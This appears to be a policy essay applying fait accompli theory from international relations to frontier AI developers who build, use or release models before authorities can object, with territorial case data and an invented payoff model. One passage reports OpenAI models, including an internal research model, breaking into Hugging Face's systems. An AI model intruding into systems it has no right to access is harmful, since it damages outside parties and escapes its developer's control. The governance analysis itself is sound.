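# Fait accompli strategies by AI developers and how governance can deter them

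## What a fait accompli is, and how an AI developer could present one

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one party takes unilaterally, hoping the other side will accept it rather than escalate to reverse it. The term comes from diplomacy and the study of war, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is a standard example.

Something similar could happen between a government and a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability that exists. Such a company could build a powerful model and start using it or release it before any authority could object. The authority would then have to accept the model or fight to remove it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition of "frontier". The safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul use a definition that changes as models improve,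 covering general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models.

### The man with the wallet

The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates the fait accompli with a robbery. A criminal with a gun meets a wealthy man who is holding his wallet. The criminal can use brute force by shooting the man and taking the wallet, or coercion by demanding the wallet and threatening to shoot. He can also attempt a fait accompli by grabbing the wallet and betting that the owner will not attack him to get it back. Altman's historical examples are Kuwait in 1990 for brute force, the Sudetenland in 1938 for coercion, and Crimea for the fait accompli.

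The older theory had only two of these categories. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted "taking what you want" with "making someone give it to you". Grabbing the wallet is a kind of taking, but it leaves the owner able to fight, so the outcome still depends on what he decides to do. The aim has to be limited because an owner who stands to lose everything will fight.

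A fait accompli also doesn't require a credible threat beforehand. A man who demands a wallet gets it only if his victim believes the threat, whereas a man who grabs it needs to be believed only afterwards, when a reputation for violence helps him keep it. Surprise often helps too, as Altman notes. The fait accompli has become the main way states seize territory, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book on conquest.

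A fait accompli does not require soldiers. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, points to Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which scholars often cite as a fait accompli although President Nasser made no threat in carrying it out. It also brought on an Israeli invasion, which Nasser probably did not intend. Jackson distinguishes sudden moves like this from gradual ones, such as salami tactics, in which a series of steps, each too small to provoke a response, adds up to a large gain.

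Hastey (2020), in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, defines a fait accompli as a unilateral revision of the status quo "in an ongoing dispute over some distribution of benefits". This definition is broader than Altman's because it doesn't require the actor to hope that the other side will give way. But it does require an existing dispute, a condition that matters a good deal for companies.

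### Who has to start the fight

Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence explains why the grab is attractive. Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from changing the status quo, while compellence uses a threat to make someone change what they are doing or undo what they have done. Schelling illustrates the difference in *The Art of Commitment* with two cars. A driver who parks across the road only has to stay there, because the oncoming driver decides whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has a harder job. He must drive toward it so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the crash, by moving.

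Compellence has other difficulties. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, as its maker hopes it will, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, since otherwise "tomorrow never comes". The demand is also harder to specify, because "go back" leaves open how far, while "stop where you are" is clear. Finally, the target needs some reason to believe that giving way will not bring a second demand, which is hard to show in advance.

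A fait accompli puts the defender in a harder position. Before the grab, the owner of the wallet only had to deter the thief. Afterwards he must compel the thief to give it back, and he has to make the first violent move himself. Jackson quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who called the fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate" or else stand down. In Jackson's reading, most of the classic writers on crises, including Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, mentioned the tactic only in passing. In a formal model by Fearon, one state chooses a new division of territory, and the other can only accept it or go to war to reverse it.

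Schelling makes the same point with a story about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who liked to remark that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone pointed out that this was also true for the Soviet side, he agreed, but answered that it was the West that would "have to cross a frontier". Both sides feared war equally, so the advantage lay with the side that did not have to act.

The defender sometimes wins from the worse position. In 1945 French troops occupied a province in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army could not do without those supplies, so the French withdrew. Truman could easily keep up this pressure, and it did not require sending troops for the French to fight.

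Preventing the grab is still easier than undoing it, and defenders try to do so mainly with red lines and tripwires. A red line is a stated limit whose crossing is supposed to bring a response. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes crises as a contest between a challenger looking for gains to take and a defender trying to draw lines that will stop it. A tripwire is an arrangement made in advance so that crossing a limit is noticed and sets off a response. Schelling's example is the garrison in West Berlin. Some 7,000 American soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it almost impossible for the US government not to respond. The American commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, which let the Western governments conclude, when the Berlin Wall went up, that they were not obliged to use force.

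### From states to companies

The parts of the theory carry over to AI roughly as follows.

| Part | Between states | Between a developer and an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Russia in 2014 | A frontier developer |
| Defender | Ukraine and its partners | A regulator, a court or a government |
| Gain | Crimea | A model built, used or released |
| Escalation | An attack to recover the territory | A fine, a lawsuit, an order to stop or withdraw the model |
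| Red line | A border | A level of capability, or a step that needs notice or consent |
| Tripwire | The Berlin garrison | A test or report whose result sets off a response |

Some of this framework fits AI developers well. A company cannot normally defeat a state, so brute force is not normally an option. A model powerful enough to leave a government unable to respond would no longer be a limited gain, and the framework would stop applying. Coercion is still possible. A developer that threatened to move abroad unless legislators dropped a bill would be demanding a concession in Altman's sense. A developer that went ahead with the model, expecting the authority to decide that a confrontation was not worth it, would be presenting a fait accompli.

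The analogy is weakest on permission, because Crimea belonged to someone else, while a new AI model belongs to the company that trained it, and in many cases no one else has a recognised right to refuse. Whether others should have that right is now in dispute. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that, in October 2026, Anthropic told the governor of California that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. That power would give the state a defined role as defender.

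Governments also make informal requests. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Whether or not such a request is legally binding, the company then knows that the government objects to an immediate general release. If it released the model to everyone the next morning anyway, it would come close to meeting the strict definition of a fait accompli.

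AI developers have drawn many of their own red lines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, quotes one version of Amazon's promise that a model reaching a Critical Capability Threshold "will not be publicly deployed without appropriate risk mitigation measures". The company that might cross this line also wrote it and can change it. The wording also leaves open how Amazon may use such a model internally.

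### Four forms

**Secret development.** The developer trains a kind of model that an authority would have wanted to know about, and the authority learns of it only once the model exists. The developer gains the capability itself. Secrecy alone does not make this a fait accompli, because nobody has to acquiesce to a model that stays hidden forever. The developer is betting that the authority will acquiesce when it finds out. By then the authority can no longer prevent the training and can only try to restrict what follows. Even if it ordered the model deleted, the staff would still know what they learned in making it.

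**Internal deployment** is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this from development, in which a tool exists but is not yet operational. An internally deployed system is already doing work and producing value. A system used only internally generates none of the user reports, press coverage or outside research that products on sale do. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in 2025 that the most advanced systems might stay internal for long periods, perhaps for as long as they are used.

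The law partly addresses this practice. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. But an authority faces a harder choice if it learns of a system only after a company has reorganised its research around that system.

**Public release.** A developer cannot hide that it is selling a model, so this strategy has to rely on speed. The developer releases the model before the authority decides whether to object, then counts on the model's customers and revenue to make objecting harder. The developer can still reverse the release by switching off access, as long as the model runs on computers it controls.

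**Open-weights release.** A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. In an open-weights release, anyone can download them, so copies cannot be recalled. This changes the logic of the two cars, because once the files have spread, no threat can make the developer restore the earlier situation. The authority can still punish the company or pursue some of the people who hold copies, but if it wants to prevent the release, its threat has to work beforehand. The developer is betting only on the size of the penalty.

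A single model can pass through several of these forms, and the earlier ones can contribute to the later ones. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of release because companies use their most capable systems to speed up the research that produces their next public models. An authority that monitors only releases may therefore see only the last step.

### What does not count, and the problem of intent

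A fast release is not a fait accompli in the strict sense if it is lawful and the company announced it beforehand, because anyone with standing to refuse still had the chance to do so. The authority may later regret its silence and find the release hard to undo, but that difficulty does not prove that the company meant to deprive it of a choice. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 openly. After the model was suspended, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned developers that their flagship products "can be suspended with little warning". That episode is a case of reversal, not a fait accompli. Concealing a breach is not a fait accompli either if the company hopes that no one will ever find out.

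An accident is not a fait accompli, because a fait accompli is deliberate. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later disclosed in its technical report that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The incident shows that an unreleased model can affect outsiders, but not that OpenAI was trying to present anyone with a fait accompli.

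A fait accompli differs from all these cases in the actor's state of mind. The actor expects someone to object and hopes they will then let it go. When the actor is a state, observers can often infer this from the act. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, argues that a government that sends troops to take a small piece of disputed land is signalling that it does not want a full war over it. The inference is reasonable because armies rarely occupy a province by accident.

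Companies often do things whose motive is unclear. Six months of unannounced internal use might mean that managers hoped to forestall a regulator, but they might equally have been testing the model, guarding a trade secret, or short of the computing power to serve the public. Competition can also produce this pattern without any plan. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers are handing more and more of their research to internal AI agents, and that they disclose this voluntarily and sporadically. The paper attributes this to competitive pressure and strategic advantage, and does not cite a wish to outmanoeuvre the authorities.

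Fait accompli strategies have a long record in military affairs, yet a commentary in War on the Rocks cautions that there is "not much evidence" that adversaries of the United States have such plans against it. The standard of evidence for accusing a company should be at least as high. Good evidence would be internal documents showing that managers expected an objection and timed a step to get ahead of it, or false statements to an authority that had asked about it. A rush to finish just before a new rule takes effect would be weaker evidence, since firms in every industry do that. None of the company conduct described above is accompanied by the stronger kind of evidence.

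This uncertainty affects the choice of remedy. A threat can deter only a developer that weighs the likely response before acting. A company that drifts into the same position through a series of convenient steps may never do that, so requiring it to give notice before each step may work better than a heavy penalty afterward.

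## What the record of territorial seizures shows

If a defender is worse off after a grab, states should tend to take what they want instead of demanding it, and threats to undo a grab should usually fail. Altman has collected data on territory that are relevant to both predictions. Territory is useful here because it is usually clear which state controls a piece of land and how long it has done so.

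### How Altman counted

Each entry in Altman's dataset is a land grab, a military deployment that seizes part of another state's claimed territory, intending to keep it. Altman treats land grabs as faits accomplis. He classifies attempts to conquer whole states as brute force, and land that a state handed over after a publicly declared threat as a coerced cession.

In his 2017 article on these data, *By fait accompli, not coercion*, Altman counts 112 land grabs and only 13 coerced cessions between 1918 and 2016. The accepted manuscript stopped at 2015 and had 105 land grabs and 12 coerced cessions. Both land grab totals include victims' immediate attempts to seize the land back, which Altman entered as separate land grabs. Excluding these attempts leaves 84 distinct cases in the published version, as Zachary Keck pointed out in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*.

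Crimea is the most recent land grab in the published set, so none of the seven additional cases came from the added year. Altman must have found or reclassified cases from earlier decades.

Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, uses a larger set of 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center. "Conquest attempt" is a wider category than "land grab", so the difference between 112 and 175 is not a count of new land grabs. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) used the term for attempts to conquer entire states as well as parts of them.

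| Version | Years | Land grabs | First moves only | Coerced cessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted manuscript | 1918–2015 | 105 | 77 | 12 |
| Published article | 1918–2016 | 112 | 84 | 13 |
| Published article, postwar part | 1945–2016 | 82 | – | 2 |
| *Taking Territory* | 1918–2024 | 175 conquest attempts of all sizes | – | – |

Land grabs outnumber coerced cessions by between eight and nine to one in both versions of the article, and by 41 to one from 1945 onward. By subtraction, 11 of the 13 coerced cessions happened before 1945.

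These ratios show that states seeking land have mostly used their troops to take it, and that since 1945 they have almost never gained it through open threats. This does not mean that a grab is more likely to succeed than a threat, because Altman counts cessions and so omits threats that failed and threats that governments made in private.

### How often a grab succeeds

A challenger who hopes the other side will let a seizure go is wrong fairly often. Of the 77 first moves, 28 met an immediate counter-seizure and 28 (36%) were followed by war. These are not necessarily the same 28 cases, since war can begin without a counter-seizure or fail to follow one. The outcome figures all come from the accepted manuscript.

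In 52 of the 105 land grabs in Altman's data, the state that seized the land still held it at the end of the dispute. In 42, it held the land for ten years without a break. The 105 include cases in which a victim took its land back. Each successful retaking adds one failure and one success to the data, which pulls the overall rate toward half however well the first movers did. The figures therefore support the conclusion that many seizures last and many do not, but not that a fait accompli works about half the time.

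The danger also depends heavily on the target. In his 2018 presentation, Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, 28 of them unique cases. Only the seizure of the Falklands led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. Other small seizures have led to fighting between nuclear powers. Altman lists two such conflicts, between China and the Soviet Union over Zhenbao Island in 1969 and between Pakistan and India at Kargil in 1999, as reasons to take the fait accompli seriously.

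Challengers seem to have adapted to these risks. Altman found that before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. More recently, they have tended to seize small areas and then try to avoid a war, and they have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison. An AI developer would follow the same pattern if it chose a step that no law yet covered and no agency was watching.

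### Crimea and the Falklands

Russia took Crimea in about a month. Pro-Western forces ousted Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, on 22 February 2014. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2017) describes how Russia then used naval infantry already on the peninsula and secretly brought in special forces, disguising the movements with a snap military exercise. Russia advertised the exercise as involving 150,000 troops, which drew attention to the possibility of a much larger invasion. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) judged that the exercise also diverted attention from Crimea.

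By 26 March 2014, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The Crimean Operation*, Russian flags were reportedly flying over all 193 Ukrainian military sites in Crimea, and Ukraine had decided to withdraw its remaining troops. Russia still held the peninsula in April 2026, four years into its full-scale war with Ukraine.

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. The occupation was easy because the British garrison was small and Britain could not reinforce it quickly. *Compellence as a Counter to Fait Accompli* (Ohnishi, 2023), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reports that Argentina's military government had originally planned to expel the garrison and the British officials, withdraw its own troops, leave the islands under international administration and negotiate. But the Argentine public greeted the landing so enthusiastically that the head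 of the government announced that Argentina would never leave. Britain sent a force to retake the islands, and the Argentine troops surrendered in June.

The size of the gain does not explain why Russia kept Crimea and Argentina lost the Falklands. Crimea covers about 27,000 square kilometres, by the figures in the blog post *The Ukraine War in Numbers* (Sean, 2026), and had some two million inhabitants. The Falklands are less than half as large and had fewer than 2,000. Size probably does set an upper limit on what a state can seize without a fight. Keck wrote, years before the full-scale invasion, that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had gone for Kyiv instead of Crimea, and Ukraine did fight when Russia went for Kyiv in 2022.

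A garrison protects a place only if someone is prepared to order it to fight. Kofman and colleagues found that Ukraine had the stronger forces overall in Crimea in 2014, but those forces offered no resistance. The new government in Kyiv had only just taken power. A challenger may be able to guess from the state of politics in the capital whether anyone will give the order to fight.

The clearest difference is that Russia judged its opponent correctly and Argentina did not. Argentina's leaders thought Britain would not fight for the islands, because it was cutting its navy to save money, the islands were thousands of miles from Britain, and the British government seemed to have more important things to worry about. They also expected the United States to stay neutral, because it needed Argentina for its policy in South America. They were so sure that they had not prepared to defend the islands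 against a British attempt to retake them. American diplomats warned them repeatedly that Britain was preparing to fight and would win, and that the United States would take Britain's side, but the Argentine government did not change its mind.

Weak governments may be especially prone to this mistake. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a dissertation whose cases include the Falklands, finds that states make riskier land grabs when they have poor information and their leaders face a high risk of overthrow. According to Altman's book, the motives for land grabs often have to do with image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, and the value of the land can be secondary.

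Britain also had the means to reverse the seizure, while Ukraine in 2014 had an unstable government and a much stronger neighbour. Kofman and colleagues warn against treating Crimea as a model, because Russia already had a naval base and legal rights to move troops there, and most people there spoke Russian. When Russia tried to gain influence in eastern Ukraine the same year by stirring up protests, it had to improvise repeatedly, and in August it had to send in regular units.

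### Threats rarely undo a seizure

Before it attacked, Britain demanded that Argentina leave, and the demand failed. Such demands usually fail. Ohnishi started from an existing dataset of 210 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state tried to make another do something. He searched the 104 made after the Second World War for demands to undo a fait accompli. He counted a case only if the status quo had already clearly changed and the state that changed it wanted to keep the result. The second condition excluded hostage-taking and captured ships.

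The threat worked in one of the ten cases he found. Threats succeeded 41.4% of the time in the whole dataset, and 33.3% of the time after the war.

Ohnishi's idea of a fait accompli is broader than Altman's. He includes Kuwait, which Altman classes as brute force, and changes that involved no land, such as Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal and Syria's placing of anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon in 1981. The one case in which a threat succeeded in reversing a fait accompli also involved no land. In 1962 the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba after an American blockade and an ultimatum. The threat alone does not explain the withdrawal, since the United States also promised not to invade Cuba and to take its own missiles out of Turkey.

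All nine failures led to fighting. In six, the defender or its allies later restored the earlier situation by force, as Britain did in the Falklands. Faits accomplis in this group could therefore often be reversed, but hardly ever by threats.

Altman's data support the same conclusion. He found only one land grab that a threat reversed, the 1937 seizure of islands in the Amur River, on the border between the Soviet Union and Japanese-controlled Manchuria. His exception differs from Ohnishi's because the Amur case predates the period Ohnishi studied, and Cuba, Ohnishi's one exception, was not a land grab.

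Ohnishi found that in five of the nine failures, the state that seized the territory believed its opponent was unwilling to use force. In seven, it believed it could hold its own in a fight. Every failure involved at least one of these beliefs. Some of the beliefs were correct, such as Pakistan's confidence in 1965 that it had the stronger position in the Rann of Kutch, a marshland it disputed with India. Others were badly wrong. President Nasser of Egypt took the British and French ultimatum over Suez for a bluff and was astonished when the attack came. Saddam Hussein thought the United States would give up the fight over Kuwait if it lost one soldier for every four Iraqis.

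In two cases, Suez and the Falklands, the seizure was also so popular at home that retreat was nearly impossible, because the government would probably have fallen. Ohnishi does not claim that this pressure alone could defeat a threat, because it never occurred without one of the other causes.

Ohnishi thinks the success rate is low because the governments that receive the threats are unusually resistant to them. A government considering a seizure asks how its opponent would respond, and if it expects a strong response, it probably doesn't try. The governments that go ahead are mostly optimistic ones, and they tend to stay optimistic when they are threatened. In at least five of the cases, Ohnishi found evidence that the optimism came before the seizure. He thinks that when a government was confident of its military strength, only fighting was likely to change its mind.

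If that explanation holds beyond these ten cases, the low rate reflects who ends up facing such threats more than how well threats work in general. The same threat, made clearly beforehand, might have deterred a less confident government from seizing the land.

### What the data leave out

A government that considered seizing an island but dropped the idea after seeing the garrison does not appear in a dataset of seizures, so nobody can use Altman's figures to work out how often deterrence succeeds. The omission also affects his finding that 36% of first moves ended in war, because the challengers had picked targets they expected to get away with seizing. A state that chose its targets less carefully would presumably end up at war more often.

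Unnoticed seizures distort the record in the other direction. If a patrol moves a border post a few kilometres into an empty valley and the neighbour never complains, historians may find no trace of it. Such a seizure would count as a success without a war, so leaving it out makes land grabs look more dangerous than they are. Altman added seven cases between the manuscript and the published article, which suggests that a longer search finds more. There is no good way to tell which of the two distortions is larger.

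Missing cases also matter to the dispute over why conquest declined after 1945. Many scholars credit a norm against changing borders by force. Altman disagrees, because seizures of small, empty and undefended places have not declined. He argues that states have become wary of starting wars but still have few scruples about taking land.

*The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (2017), a conference paper, gives some support to the older view. It finds that as the norm grew stronger, states became less likely to make new territorial claims, and existing claims became less likely to end in conquest. A list of seizures would not show how many claims were never made. Both findings could be true, since the norm may discourage most states from wanting a neighbour's land while doing little to restrain the few that still want it.

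### How far the record applies to companies

None of these percentages should carry over to AI developers, because a company's position toward an authority is very different from Argentina's toward Britain. Britain could recover the islands only by sending a fleet. An authority with a suitable law can ask a court for an order. This returns the difficult choice to the company, which must obey or openly defy the order and is now the side that would have to "cross a frontier", in Khrushchev's phrase.

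Enforcement also requires far less sacrifice than war. Courts can impose fines and police can search offices without anyone having to die, so a company has more reason to believe the threat. The nearest military parallel may be Truman's success in 1945, when he cut off supplies to the French army in Italy. Ohnishi's count excludes cases like this because it begins in 1946 and covers only military pressure. His figure of one in ten probably understates the chances of an authority facing a company that needs its permits, contracts and court protection.

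Legitimacy also helps the authority. Nasser and the Argentine generals could not retreat because their publics regarded the Suez Canal and the Falkland Islands as national property. Few people feel that way about a company's right to run a model, although customers who depend on the model may object to losing it.

The authority's main weakness is that it may not know what a developer has done. Britain learned of the Falklands landing almost at once, and anyone in Crimea could see the Russian flags, but outsiders may see no sign of a model that a company is using internally. Unnoticed seizures of territory are presumably unusual, while unnoticed use of a new AI model could be routine, so the territorial record is a poor guide to secret development. The Cuban missile crisis is a better comparison, because the Soviet Union was installing a new capability and the United States could demand its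 removal only after discovering the missile sites.

Altman's stricter test of success is whether a state held the land for ten years, but a developer may need only a few months, because companies replace their leading models quickly and can use each one to help build the next. Britain could still recover the Falklands about ten weeks after Argentina seized them. An authority that wins its case against a developer after a year may find that the company has already retired the model and kept everything it gained from it.

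Political will may be the largest difference between territorial seizures and faits accomplis by AI developers. A state that loses territory nearly always wants it back, but a government may be glad that a company on its soil has built a powerful model, even if the company ignored a rule to do so, because the model can bring tax revenue, military uses and a lead over foreign rivals. A developer may therefore have better reason to expect the government to acquiesce than Argentina had when it seized the Falklands.

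Ohnishi's argument about optimists applies to AI developers better than his numbers do, because it concerns how people decide to take a risk and does not depend on armies. Managers who deliberately go ahead without permission must already have decided that a serious response is unlikely, and a warning letter gives them little reason to reconsider. Before 1982, Britain could not easily show Argentina how it would respond to a seizure, but an authority can show companies how it responds by enforcing smaller rules against them year after year. Managers will then have seen its responses before they decide whether to take a larger step.

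## When acting first pays a developer

A developer considering going ahead without permission could ask for it instead. Asking carries no risk of a fine, and a company that gets approval need not worry that the authority will later order it to withdraw the model. States can similarly negotiate over land instead of seizing it. The political scientist Ahmer Tarar offered two explanations of why they sometimes seize it anyway, and both have equivalents for companies.

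### Why not make a deal?

Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) uses a bargaining model, described by Hastey, in which a satisfied state and a dissatisfied one dispute something divisible, such as territory. The dissatisfied state can open negotiations or take an "outside option" and seize part of the territory. Tarar keeps the balance of power between them fixed.

To seize something, the challenger has to pay for the operation and risk a war. If both sides knew exactly what the challenger would gain and lose, the defender could offer it slightly more than it would net by seizing, and both would be better off. Fearon had raised the same puzzle about war, which can break out even when both sides would prefer a settlement, so something must prevent them from reaching one.

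One obstacle is that the defender may not know how costly a seizure would be for the challenger. Suppose a strip of land is worth 30 to each side and the defender would not fight to recover it. Seizing it would cost the challenger either 5 or 20, and only the challenger knows which. If the cost is 20, the challenger would net 10 from a seizure, so it would settle for about 10. If the cost is 5, it would hold out for about 25. Offering 25 is safe but leaves the defender with only 5. Offering 10 leaves the defender with 20 if the challenger's costs are high, but with nothing if they are low. The lower offer is better on average if the defender thinks the chance of high costs is above one in four. A sensible defender will therefore sometimes offer too little and lose the land. The challenger cannot prevent this by saying its costs are low, because it would say the same if they were high.

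When an authority negotiates conditions with a developer, such as the staged access that the US government requested for GPT-5.6, it has to guess how much going ahead without agreement would harm the company through legal fees, lost government contracts and staff resignations. If its guess is too high, it may demand more testing or a longer delay than the company will accept, and the company may release the model anyway. Any company in such a negotiation has a reason to say that it is ready to release without agreement, so the authority learns little from that claim.

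The other obstacle is that negotiation gives the defender time to prepare. In Jackson's summary of Tarar, the challenger doesn't believe the defender will refrain from military preparations that would defeat the seizure or make it harder. *South China Sea*, a commentary in The National Interest, points out that an aggressor who makes a demand warns the target early by revealing its intentions. The defender could promise not to reinforce its garrison during the talks, but it would have a strong incentive to break that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

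A developer that tells an authority about an unreleased model gives the authority time to seek an injunction or draft an emergency rule. Officials may promise to treat the notice as routine, but they can't bind their successors or a minister who later hears about the model. So even a company that would have accepted reasonable conditions may prefer to say nothing until it has acted.

More information helps with only one of these obstacles. An authority that understands a company's costs can make an offer the company will accept. But if the company fears what the authority will do with advance knowledge, asking for more information makes the problem worse. A law that limited what the authority could do with a notice, or how long it could take to decide, would give the company more reason to disclose its plans.

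Tarar's explanations concern the choice before the seizure. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article about repeated small faits accomplis, also models the rival's decision afterwards. The rival accepts the new situation if it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it could expect to save. The state considering the move predicts this decision and acts if it expects its gains to exceed its losses, including any punishment.

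According to the article, a state is most likely to act when retaliating would be a heavy burden for its rival, the move would be hard to reverse, and making it would demand little of the state. The state is also more likely to act if its rival has little fear of further moves while the state expects more gains to follow. Retaliation in this model can be non-military, such as economic sanctions, so the model fits a regulator's position better than models in which the only alternative to giving way is war.

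### A worked example

The following illustrative calculation applies this reasoning to a developer. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from Tarar or any other published work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the AI model to the developer if it stays in use | 100 |
| a | Chance that the authority approves a request | 0.7 |
| D | Cost to the developer of waiting for an answer | 15 |
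| d | Chance that the authority stops an unapproved step before completion | 0.1 |
| r | Chance that the authority reverses the step after completion | 0.2 |
| k | Share of V that the developer keeps after a reversal | 0.3 |
| F | Penalty, which the developer pays only if stopped or reversed | 20 |

Asking for permission pays, on average:

aV − D

Acting first pays, on average:

−dF + (1 − d)[r(kV − F) + (1 − r)V]

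With the starting values, asking is worth 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 to the developer. If the developer acts first, there is a 10% chance that the authority stops it in time, and the developer then gets only a penalty of 20. If the developer finishes, there is a 20% chance of a reversal, after which it keeps 30 of the value and incurs the penalty, for a net gain of 10. Otherwise it keeps the full 100. A completed step is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82 on average. Including the chance of an early stop, acting first is worth 0.9 × 82 − 0.1 × 20 = 71.8, which is 16.8 more than asking.

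The next table changes the starting values, mostly one at a time.

| Change | Asking pays | Acting first pays | Better for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 71.8 | Acting first |
| Reversal more likely (r = 0.6) | 55 | 39.4 | Asking |
| Early stop more likely (d = 0.4) | 55 | 41.2 | Asking |
| Larger penalty (F = 60) | 55 | 60.6 | Acting first |
| Larger penalty, charged in every case (F = 60) | 55 | 17.4 | Asking |
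| No cost of delay (D = 0) | 70 | 71.8 | Acting first, barely |
| Reversal more likely, but the developer keeps everything (r = 0.6, k = 1) | 55 | 77.2 | Acting first |

Tripling the penalty does not deter this developer, because it has only a 28% chance of paying. The penalty would have to exceed 80 before asking became the better choice. If the developer had to pay in every case, a penalty above 22.4 would be enough. A law could come close to making payment certain by punishing the failure to ask, whether or not the authority withdrew the model. But the authority would have to find out about every unapproved step, and a developer that can hide its actions still has a good chance of paying nothing.

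A higher chance of being stopped or reversed deters a developer more than a larger penalty does, because the developer loses the use of the model as well as paying. Asking permission first becomes the better choice once the chance of reversal, r, passes about 0.41 or the chance of being stopped early, d, passes about 0.26. Raising d by one percentage point reduces the developer's expected gain slightly more than raising r by one point, since a company that is stopped early keeps none of the value. Disclosure duties and waiting periods can raise d, and a credible power to order a model's withdrawal can raise r.

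In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman advises states to concentrate on deterrence and reversal rather than defence. This makes sense for a state that cannot garrison every island. Similarly, an authority that can't watch every data centre may find r easier to raise than d, even though each point of d is worth more.

The last row of the table resembles an open-weights release. When nobody can recall the copies, a reversal order does little except trigger the penalty. The payoff from acting first is then 77.2, higher than at the start, although the authority is now three times as likely to respond. With r at 0.6, acting first is the better choice whenever the developer would keep more than about 59% of the value after a reversal.

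In the formula, k and r are independent, but in practice they are probably linked, and both can change as a model stays in use. *Salami Tactics* argues that once the old situation cannot be restored, retaliation can only punish, which "may be morally satisfying but strategically counterproductive". An authority that expects to recover little has less reason to try, so a developer that raises k may also lower r.

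Removing the loss from delay doesn't quite deter the developer either, but it reduces the advantage of acting first from 16.8 to 1.8. A penalty of 27 would then be enough to deter it, compared with more than 80 before. An authority that can answer requests quickly can therefore deter developers with much milder penalties than a slow one.

The chance of approval matters too, because a developer whose model the authority would probably refuse has little to gain by asking. If a falls to 0.3, asking is worth only 15, and none of the changes in the table would deter the developer. Even with the penalty of 60 in every case, acting first is worth slightly more, at 17.4. To deter the developer, the chance of reversal would have to be above 90%. If the authority refuses models because they are dangerous, the developers with the most dangerous models have the strongest reason not to ask. The authority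 would presumably also try harder to reverse a release that it would have refused, which makes reversal more likely for these models, though perhaps not as likely as 90%.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out reputation. A company that defied an authority might lose staff, investors or government customers even if the authority did nothing. Such a loss works like a penalty that applies in every case, so at the starting values a loss of 17 would be enough to make asking the better choice. Acting first might also help a company's reputation, since some customers may prefer a company that releases its products before others do.

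The formula also covers only a single decision, whereas developers bring one model after another to the same authorities. Suppose that acting first made officials suspicious and lowered the chance of approval by six percentage points for each of the next three models, which are worth 100 apiece. The developer would lose an expected 18 and would have done better to ask. If the authority lets the first step go, managers will expect less resistance next time. *Salami Tactics* adds that even a failed attempt can show how hard a rival is willing to compete.

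Competition can raise D, the loss from waiting, well above 15. If a rival is likely to release while the developer waits, D might be 40, and asking would yield only 30. Raising r to 0.6 or d to 0.4 would no longer be enough. A developer loses less by waiting if a rule makes the whole industry wait. The rule has to cover foreign rivals too, or their releases will keep D high.

The figures also omit liability for harm. If a model injures people or enables a crime, a court may order the developer to pay far more than F. That risk lowers the return on acting first, but it also lowers the return on asking unless approval gives the developer some protection from lawsuits. All the figures are returns to the developer and exclude the harm or benefit to everyone else. A result of 71.8 means that acting first is profitable, but not that the public would be better off if the developer had waited, since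 the model might be harmless and useful.

Developers and authorities also make mistakes. A developer's decision depends on what its managers believe r to be. If the true chance of reversal is 0.6 but they think it is 0.2, they will expect 71.8 and go ahead, although the average result will be 39.4. Argentina's generals made this kind of mistake over the Falklands. An authority can refuse a safe model or punish a company that complied, and both errors make asking permission less attractive. A penalty deters only if companies that ask are much less likely to pay it than companies that don't.

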